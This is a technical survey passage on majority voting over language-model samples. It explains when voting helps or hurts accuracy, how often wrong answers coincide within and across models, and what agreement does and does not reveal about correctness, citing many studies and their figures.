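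In these experiments accuracy rose with the number of samples and levelled off, usually after five or ten. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that adding samples could eventually lower accuracy. They put multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On a set of 500 factual claims, which the model had to classify as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000. On one claim GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote was almost certain to pick the wrong one.

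Chen and colleagues explained this rise and fall in accuracy with a model of two-option questions, some easy and some hard. Suppose a single answer is right 85% of the time on the 60% of questions that are easy, and 40% of the time on the rest. A single answer is then right 67% of the time overall, and a vote over five answers is right 71% of the time. With 101 answers, accuracy falls to 61%, and it approaches 60% as more are added. Five answers already bring accuracy on the easy questions to 97%, so more can add little there. On the hard questions, a vote over five is still right 32% of the time, but this falls toward zero as answers are added.

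Chen and colleagues also derived the best number of votes. Let α be the share of easy questions, and let $\theta_E$ and $\theta_H$ be the chance of a right answer on an easy and a hard one. If $\theta_E$ lies further from one half than $\theta_H$, and voting helps at first, accuracy peaks near

$$n^* = \frac{2\,\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2\theta_E-1}{1-2\theta_H}\right)}{\ln\dfrac{\theta_H(1-\theta_H)}{\theta_E(1-\theta_E)}}.$$

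In the example, this is 5.2, and the best odd number is five. The formula comes from setting the gain from two more votes on easy questions equal to the loss on hard ones. Real test sets contain more than two levels of difficulty, so Chen and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve to a small number of calls. It predicted GPT-3.5's accuracy at other numbers of calls well.

### Coverage and voting

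A model's samples often include the right answer even when it isn't the most common one. *Coverage* is the share of questions on which at least one sampled answer is correct. If each sample is correct with probability θ, the chance that *n* samples include a correct answer is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. For the question with 40% correct answers, this chance passes 99% after ten samples, while the chance that the vote is correct falls towards zero as samples are added. Higher coverage leads to more correct final answers only if something can recognise the correct samples, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a computer program.

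Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting for three models. The GSM8K answers came from a collection of up to 10,000 answers per problem, released with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024).

| Test and model | Samples per problem | One answer | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
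| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On about one in eight GSM8K problems, the 8B model found the right answer at least once, but voting did not select it. Coverage may overstate the model's ability here, because the answers to grade-school problems are often small whole numbers, and in 10,000 attempts faulty reasoning can produce the right one by luck.

The MATH-500 results show how much voting can gain when errors are scattered. Llama-3.2-1B gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet its most common answer was correct on 45%. More than half of the problems that voting got right were therefore ones the model usually got wrong. Voting accuracy levelled off at about 64 samples.

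Bay and Yearick suggest judging how many samples a vote needs by the effective number of answers, 1/Σ*p*(*a*)², where *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a*. If *k* answers are equally likely, this number is *k*. Its median on MATH-500 was about 13. It is unreliable for a single question because it doesn't measure how close the two leading answers are. The question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time has fewer than three effective answers, yet the result of the vote is still very uncertain after 40 samples. Averages over many questions stabilize with fewer samples, since close votes may be rare or may cancel one another out.

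For the 8B model on GSM8K, ρ was 0.47, so even 10,000 answers to each problem count as only about two independent ones. Bay and Yearick apply this limit to measuring a model's average score, not to the accuracy of the vote. New problems improve that measurement more than further answers to the old ones do.

### Records that leave out the answers

Many evaluations store only whether each answer was right. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) showed in *Which Answers Agree?* that this is little help in predicting how well voting will work. In their example, eight of 20 responses to a question are correct and 12 are wrong, and the vote uses nine of the 20, drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

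When the wrong responses all agree, the right answer needs at least five of the nine votes to win, but on average it gets only 3.6. When the wrong responses all differ, each gets only one vote, so two correct responses are enough to win. If only one response is correct, all nine answers tie. Gui and colleagues proved that every other way of grouping the wrong responses gives an accuracy between these two extremes.

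The uncertainty is large in practice too. Gui and colleagues studied 80 stored answers to each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test with up to ten options per question. The answers came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent model from Alibaba, and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three settings for how long it reasons. Using only the record of right and wrong answers, they could narrow the accuracy of a nine-answer vote to a range 16 to 33 percentage points wide. Adding the number of responses with no valid answer and the number of options for each question reduced the width to between 8 and 14 points. Counts of each answer removed the uncertainty.

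The result of a vote depends on which answers are counted as the same. In one mathematics problem that Gui and colleagues examined, four correct responses gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5. Their program treated these equal values as different answers, which split the correct vote. On MATH-500, one small model's voting accuracy was 55% with one answer-extraction program and 37% with another.

### Harm to single questions and the average gain

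In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. He sampled two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, 64 times each on every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. For each question, he compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a vote over all 64. He formed his hypotheses using 47 of the questions and publicly committed to them before analysing the other 151.

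Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Both results are possible because voting lowers accuracy on any question where the model's most common answer is wrong but it sometimes gives the right one. Qwen's vote was right on about 37% of the questions, so its most common answer was wrong on roughly 63%. In a later run, Qwen never answered ten of the questions (5%) correctly, so voting could not lower accuracy on those. Subtracting them leaves about 58%, close to the measured 56.6%. Voting should therefore lower accuracy on most questions for any model whose most common answer is usually wrong.

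The count also ignores the size of each loss, which can't exceed a single answer's accuracy on that question. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

Someone who doesn't know which kind of question he faces should go by the average, and on average voting did not lower accuracy. But Qwen's whole gain came from the 47 questions used to form the hypotheses, which happened to be easier. On the 151 held-out questions, its accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. Llama's accuracy on the held-out questions rose from 25.2% to 30.5%, but it started at about the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

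Identifying the harmful cases in advance would raise accuracy considerably. If someone who knew the answers had chosen the best number of samples for each question, accuracy would have been 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Part of this improvement is luck, because the number was chosen using the same samples that were then scored. Bahuguna estimates the realistic room for improvement over a single answer at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

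Bahuguna tried to capture the possible improvement over plain voting without knowing the correct answers. Under one rule, he drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least six agreed on it, and otherwise took a vote over 64. This used about a third fewer samples than always voting, but accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. He found no explanation for the rule's failure to improve accuracy, and his data do not rule out a useful rule of this kind. For Qwen, the estimated share of the possible improvement captured was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −89% to 68%.

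Another rule used voting only when the model's probabilities showed that it was uncertain, on average, about the next piece of text. This failed too, probably because an average response had 602 pieces and only one of them was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was. When Bahuguna looked at the answer letter alone, he found that Qwen typically gave it odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option, even in responses that contradicted its most common answer. Across questions, correct answers had very high odds slightly more often than wrong ones. He found no such difference among different answers to the same question, and he did not build a rule from this measure.

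Bahuguna also reconstructed a method that follows from Chen and colleagues' work, which estimates the best number of votes from a few samples. He first reported that it beat a simpler method with eight samples, but later withdrew the claim because the advantage appeared in only 14 of 20 reruns and he had required 16. A workshop accepted the first version of his paper, which contained the rates of harm and the two failed rules. The results on answer letters came later, covered only Qwen, and were not peer reviewed. Bahuguna tried to repeat them on a second model, but too many of its responses were cut off before they reached an answer.

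All the Llama and Qwen2.5 models in these studies date from 2024, and most are small. The four newer configurations that Gui and colleagues examined are more accurate. Voting over nine answers, they got 39% to 66% of SuperGPQA questions right. Voting over 17 answers instead of nine raised their average accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Across 14 sets of answers from older models, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.3.

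It is unclear how often voting reduces accuracy on individual questions for the strongest current models. Bahuguna tried to test three models trained to reason at length, but one was not available from his provider, and the other two often reached their output limit before answering. For any model sampled independently from a fixed prompt, the vote converges to the model's most likely answer as samples are added. A stronger model's most likely answer should be correct on more questions, so voting should do harm on fewer, but more samples still won't correct the questions on which it usually gives the same wrong answer.

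## Why one model's wrong answers agree, and what agreement still tells us

When a model usually gets a question wrong, a vote can still succeed if the wrong answers differ from one another. The *collision rate* measures how often they coincide. It is the probability that two wrong answers drawn for the same question are the same wrong answer. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question, and $n_a$ of them are the answer *a*, the collision rate is

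$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The collision rate is the fraction of ordered pairs of wrong answers that match. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly eight times, giving 12 six times and 15 twice. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs. The 12s form 6 × 5 = 30 matching pairs and the 15s form 2 × 1 = 2, so the collision rate is 32/56, or 57%.

The collision rate determines roughly how accurate a model must be for a large vote to succeed. Over many samples, the most common wrong answer makes up between *C* and √*C* of all wrong answers. If θ is again the chance that a single answer is right, the right answer is sure to win when θ > (1 − θ)√*C* and sure to lose when θ < (1 − θ)*C*. With a collision rate of 25%, the right answer wins if the model is right more than a third of the time and loses if it is right less than a fifth of the time. At 81%, it wins if the model is right more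 than 47% of the time and loses below 45%. As the collision rate approaches 100%, both limits approach one half, as on a question with only two options.

### Collisions with reasoning on and off

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) investigated whether this makes their wrong answers more alike. Althoubi used Alibaba's Qwen3 because a user can switch its reasoning on or off without changing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in training and size as well, so comparing them would not show whether reasoning was responsible.

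The experiment covered Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each in both modes, and four models from the Olmo and Gemma families. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples. Three of the five tests (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) are competition mathematics with free-form answers. GPQA Diamond has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten. The table shows Qwen3's average collision rates.

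| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

Reasoning raised the collision rate in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. The comparisons are not independent, because they come from two models of one family on the same five tests. If they were independent, and increases and decreases were equally likely, all ten would show an increase about once in a thousand times.

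The two modes also contribute different problems to these averages. A collision rate can be calculated only for problems where a model gives at least two wrong answers, and the 8B model did so on 117 MATH-500 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such problems, and in the other nine the rate was still higher with reasoning, by a median of 12 points. Most of these nine differences are individually uncertain, since only three have 95% intervals that exclude zero (the paper's caption counts four), compared with six of the ten original differences. Nobody appears to have replicated the result yet.

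On the mathematics tests, reasoning also reduced the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of what it was. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are as varied as before.

The collision rate can rise without any particular mistake becoming more common. Suppose that without reasoning a model gives the same wrong answer three times out of eight and five different wrong answers the other five times. The collision rate is 6/56, or 11%. If reasoning corrects only the five scattered mistakes, the three remaining wrong answers are identical and the rate rises to 100%, but the right answer now wins the vote five to three. Althoubi's figures don't show how much of the rise happens this way.

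### Why total accuracy hardly suffers

The pattern of wrong answers matters mainly on questions where fewer than half of the samples are right, since otherwise the vote almost always succeeds. Averaged over the ten comparisons, Qwen3 got three or fewer of its eight samples right on 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with reasoning on. The set of questions where the pattern of errors could decide the vote was therefore about 2.7 times smaller with reasoning on. It shrank in every comparison, by a factor ranging from 1.4 on GPQA Diamond to 6.5 on AMC.

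These two effects of reasoning roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the four reasoning configurations and by 3.5 points for the four others. The reasoning models had little left to gain because they were already right about 96% of the time. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the single-answer errors. On the other four tests, it removed 16% of the errors with reasoning and 9% without.

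Any harm should show up on questions where one to three of the eight samples are right. On those questions, the vote chose the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. The difference is in the expected direction (p = 0.10), but reasoning models had few such questions, and Althoubi treats the result only as supporting evidence.

### Confidence-weighted voting

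A vote might do better if confident answers counted for more. In *confidence-weighted voting*, each answer $a_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the answer with the largest total weight wins:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a].$$

Self-consistency, or plain voting, is weighted voting in which every weight is 1. Althoubi based the weights on six kinds of signal, including the probability the model assigned to its final answer, the length of the response and the number of hedging words such as "perhaps". A seventh method combined all six. Althoubi compared each method with plain voting across eight model configurations and five tests, for a total of 280 comparisons.

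None of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple testing. Without that correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. Weighted and plain voting agreed on 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. On the remaining 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting may therefore help slightly, but on MATH-500 the average improvement was only 0.15 percentage points.

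Weighting helps only if wrong answers tend to get lower weights, and the signals did not reliably give them lower weights. In the combined method for Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the final answer counted in favour of that answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi suggests that a reasoning model's chain of reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly it was settled. This fits Bahuguna's finding that Qwen2.5 was nearly certain of its answer letter even in responses that contradicted its most common answer. The experiment did not cover methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote, or votes over more than eight samples.

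### Proposed causes

A model may repeat the same mistake because many questions have one especially attractive wrong answer, which is the simplest of several explanations researchers have suggested. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 without reasoning had a collision rate (how often two wrong answers to the same question match) of about 60%, compared with the 11% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over nine wrong options.

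Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much agreement such preferences account for in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They used data released by Ding (2026) in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, where 53 participants in a graduate course put GPQA and AIME questions to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each participant collected 50 answers per question. Whenever a wrong answer won the vote among those 50, Zhang and colleagues used other participants' runs of the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated 50 independent answers with those frequencies, kept the simulated votes that a wrong answer also won, and compared the winner's average share in them with its average share in the real votes.

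The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. With wrong answers spread evenly instead, it reproduced only 34% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues also drew their own samples from five open-weight models: two sizes of Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8-27B and two sizes of Gemma 4. With one fixed prompt, the models' preferences for particular answers accounted for nearly all the agreement on both tests, as expected if the samples are independent given the question.

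The shortfall for GPT-4.1 may be because the course participants wrote their own prompts, and a model's errors can depend on the wording. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from run to run, the simulated agreement on AIME exceeded the observed agreement. However, the models and the collection method changed together, so their effects can't be separated with these data. The simulation also doesn't explain why a model gives one wrong answer more often than others.

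On multiple-choice tests, a model may prefer an option partly because of its position. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, taking 50 samples each time. The winning option had the same content in both random orders on only 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for mini. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although it was correct in a quarter of the original questions.

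Shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of mini's votes from 50% to 29%, but the confidence intervals overlap. A fixed preference for certain letters would not explain such a drop by itself, because the correct answers to the questions Ding chose were already spread evenly over the four letters. The changes in the winning answer are probably better evidence that position matters.

A preference for certain answer positions can't explain collisions on free-form mathematics. Althoubi argues that it can't explain the effect of reasoning on multiple-choice tests either, because the preference comes from the weights and the prompt, which were the same in both modes. This argument isn't conclusive, since the same weights could produce a stronger preference in one mode than in the other.

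Misconceptions in the training data are another possible cause. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples and in its greedy response. On trivia and science questions, these errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent as models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families got larger, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. This might well happen if larger models learn their training data more thoroughly, since they would learn its mistakes too.

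Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the data only as a possible cause, and did not trace any error to its source. They report that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that widely shared misconceptions are not the main cause. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the tests. Ding found GPQA questions that seem ambiguous or mislabelled, including one where the models consistently contradicted the official answer.

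The last proposed cause is the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train a model to give responses that people rate highly, or answers that a program can verify. This may concentrate the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct. Ding suggests this may explain GPT-4.1's high agreement but did not test it. Althoubi cites an experiment by Saha and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on verifiable answers made a model's lines of reasoning less diverse. That experiment included only responses that reached the right answer, so it doesn't show that wrong answers became more alike. Althoubi's own comparison can't test the idea because Qwen3 had the same training in both modes.

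### Agreement as a sign of correctness

As with the jurors who share their evidence, unanimity among a model's answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Suppose ten answerers, each right 70% of the time, all choose the same one of two options. If their errors are independent, that option has a 99.98% chance of being right. In the earlier mixture, θ is 0.9 on 75% of questions and 0.1 on the rest. All ten answers are then right on 26.2% of questions and wrong on 8.7%, so a unanimous answer is right 75% of the time, only five percentage points more often than a single answer.

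An influential method from 2024 used disagreement between samples to detect errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two answers belonged together if each implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. If a group *c* has probability *p*(*c*), the *semantic entropy* is

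$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c).$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and highest when they are spread evenly over many meanings. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral. A wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one in 79% of random pairs. For ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, the figure was 69%.

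Farquhar and colleagues intended the method only for arbitrary errors, such as a model sometimes naming one drug target and sometimes another. They excluded answers that are consistently wrong because of errors in the training data or systematic failures of reasoning. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the answer were right.

Tan and colleagues measured how much this exclusion matters. On errors that varied between samples, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one in 82% to 92% of pairs, across four models and two sets of questions. On errors repeated in every sample, the figure fell to between 36% and 54%, where chance would give 50%. It can fall below 50% because right answers sometimes vary in meaning, while Tan and colleagues selected these errors because they did not vary. This selection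 guaranteed that semantic entropy would fail, but not that other methods would also do worse.

Asking the model whether its answer was true worked in 67% to 85% of pairs for varying errors and in 53% to 75% for repeated ones. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity did best, but it also did worse on repeated errors (75% to 86%) than on varying ones (86% to 96%). Adding a second classifier that used another model's internal activity raised the figure for repeated errors to between 81% and 93%. The share of errors that repeat depends on the sampling settings, and Tan and colleagues used fairly low randomness, which makes repetition more likely.

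Ding's data show how often answers with high agreement are wrong. In the table, each vote covers one participant's 50 answers to one GPQA question. High agreement means at least 80% of those answers were the same. The last column is calculated from the other three and is approximate.

| Model | Votes with high agreement | All votes correct | Correct with high agreement | Correct with lower agreement |
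|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% | 35% |

For every model, high-agreement answers were more likely to be correct, but 48% of GPT-4.1's were still wrong. The largest model gave consistent answers most often, but those answers were only about four percentage points more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Across all models, prompts and both tests, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59.

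The participants had not recorded which model versions they used, so Ding repeated part of the experiment with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did, averaging 89% against 82%, but voting gave the right answer 48% of the time for both models. Ding also ran a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples per question. High-agreement answers were wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Ding could not control the samples' randomness and considers this check exploratory.

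Agreement within one run doesn't guarantee that another run will produce the same winning answer. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which GPT-4.1 mini voted on the same GPQA question. Even when at least 98% of the answers in one run were the same, the other run had a different winning answer 17% of the time, perhaps because its prompt was worded differently.

Agreement is a much better guide to correctness on mathematics. When Althoubi ranked Qwen3's MATH-500 answers by agreement, right answers ranked above wrong ones in 92% to 94% of pairs with reasoning on, and in 95% to 96% with reasoning off. On GPQA Diamond with reasoning on, right answers ranked higher in only 74% to 77% of pairs.

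Multiple-choice tests put a limit on any such signal, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model has accuracy *a* on questions where a random guess succeeds with probability *c*, and that it either knows the answer or guesses at random. It then knows a share *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the answers, and the best possible ranking places right answers above wrong ones in a share

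$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

of pairs. Gemma-3-12B was right 38.6% of the time on GPQA Diamond. By this formula it knew only 18% of the answers, and no signal could have ranked more than 73.5% of pairs correctly. Agreement managed 60.5%. The formula doesn't allow for a model that keeps choosing the same wrong option, which would mislead the signal further.

Agreement therefore usually raises the probability that an answer is correct, though by less than it would if errors were independent. It can also help decide when to stop sampling. In a simulation on his data, Ding stopped drawing answers once a consensus had formed, which took an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50 and left the error rate unchanged. A consensus that forms early is unlikely to change with more samples, whether it is right or wrong.

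### Repeated grading by one model

Many developers now use language models to grade answers, often collecting several ratings of each. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether responses to reasoning questions were correct. They collected ten ratings per item and used human labels as the correct answers. On a set with about as many correct as incorrect responses, the correlation between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten ratings therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and on this set even an unlimited number would give less than two independent ratings.

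Zhang and Martinez measured the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses, so it doesn't simply reflect the difference between the two groups. They described it with a *beta-binomial* model, a version of the earlier model of unequal difficulty in which each item's probability of acceptance comes from a beta distribution. If the average probability of acceptance is *m*, the distribution's two parameters are *ms* and (1 − *m*)*s*, where *s* = (1 − ρ)/ρ. With ρ = 0.8, *s* is 0.25 and most of the distribution lies close to 0 or 1, so a grader accepts most items either nearly every time or hardly ever.

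Statisticians can estimate a grader's error rates without human labels, but the standard method assumes that repeated ratings of a response are independent, given whether the response is correct. If a grader wrongly accepted incorrect responses 20% of the time and its errors were independent, all ten of its ratings of an incorrect response would be rejections only 11% of the time. Under this assumption, near-unanimous ratings on most responses imply that errors are rare.

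In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the standard method underestimated the total error rate. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted responses never contained the value calculated from human labels. The beta-binomial intervals contained it in 90% of cases on the balanced set, but their average width was 53 percentage points, compared with 4 for the standard method. On a harder set they contained it in only 57% of cases, mostly because some graders without a reference answer accepted incorrect responses at least as often as correct ones.

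## Voting across different models

If one model keeps giving the same wrong answer, an obvious remedy is to ask other models too. A mistake that one model repeats in every sample becomes a random error in a mixed panel, provided the other models don't share it. The gain from mixing models therefore depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Measures of shared error

One common measure is the collision rate between two models, or how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If each model picked its wrong answers at random, the rate would be 1/(*k* − 1) for a question with *k* options, or 33% with four options and 11% with ten. The rate doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, so two models that are both wrong on 2% of questions can have the same rate as two that are both wrong on 30%. A rate above chance may also mean only that one wrong option seems right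 to almost everyone.

The error correlation ρ reflects how often models fail together but ignores which wrong answers they give. Two models that both miss a question count as sharing an error even if they choose different wrong options, which splits the wrong vote. The correlation is also hard to interpret when models differ in accuracy. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, their error correlation can't exceed 0.41, even if the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses.

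Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that corrects for accuracy and counts different wrong answers as disagreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.800 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. When a model's probabilities for the options are available, Goel and colleagues use them instead of single answers. By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes. A tempting wrong option still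 raises the score, because $c_{\text{exp}}$ treats all wrong options as equally likely.

### Agreement on errors among 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Both use multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

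| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement when both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Some pairs made nearly identical errors for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the two models.

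For a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and subtracted their ratings from the models' ratings. The differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies.

In a regression that held other features fixed, two models on Hugging Face agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors 13.6 points more often than two average models. The difference on Hugging Face was 5 points.

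Better models may be converging because they learn from similar data, but there are other explanations. Two accurate models fail together only on the few questions that are hard for both, and these probably include many with an especially plausible wrong option. The official answers to some of these questions may also be wrong, so that two models that are both right count as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all questions and all wrong answers alike. All the models they studied predate the second half of 2025.

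Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the official ones, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct. Models more accurate than the grader were underrated. The inflation was often largest for models from the grader's own developer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a different model or prompt and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the rankings had been independent, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been poor candidates.

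### Nine models and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), Kohli measured how shared errors affect a vote among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tasks came from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item and the most common label counts as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two possible explanations. In the fourth task, RewardBench, it chooses the better of two responses. Kohli used 1,000 items for each task.

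| Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Vote | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. On 29 of those 51, they all gave the same wrong label, so 9% of unanimous answers were wrong. If errors were independent, unanimous answers would almost never be wrong.

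Choosing models from different developers helped little. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Rewording the prompt or making the answers more random hardly changed the average correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

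Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models the three ChaosNLI tasks and obtained only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human labels on each item, which matters when people reasonably disagree. On this measure, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would do only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people. Their results support Kohli's for these tasks, but both studies used questions from the same collection, so the results don't show that other kinds of question would give the same number.

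### Difficulty and contested labels

Kohli argues that shared difficulty explains little of the dependence. To test this, he sorted the MNLI items into three groups by how much the 100 people had disagreed, then simulated independent votes using each model's error rates within each group. Grouping by difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the real vote and the independent prediction, and 13.5% when he used ten groups.

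This result depends on measuring difficulty by human disagreement. An item can be easy for people and hard for models, and disagreement among the nine models had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among people. The earlier model of unequal difficulty defines difficulty by the voters' own accuracy on each question, and difficulty in that sense accounts for all of the correlation between their errors. On MNLI, where the nine models averaged 67.5% accuracy, a correlation of 0.39 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points in accuracy across questions. Kohli's test therefore shows that human disagreement predicts the models' shared errors poorly, but it does not establish why some items are hard for so many models.

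The labels counted as correct are also open to question. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22, fewer than half the people chose the label counted as correct. On average, 35% of the people chose the panel's wrong answer. In many of these cases, the models may have interpreted a word such as "contradiction" in one defensible way and a slim plurality of people in another.

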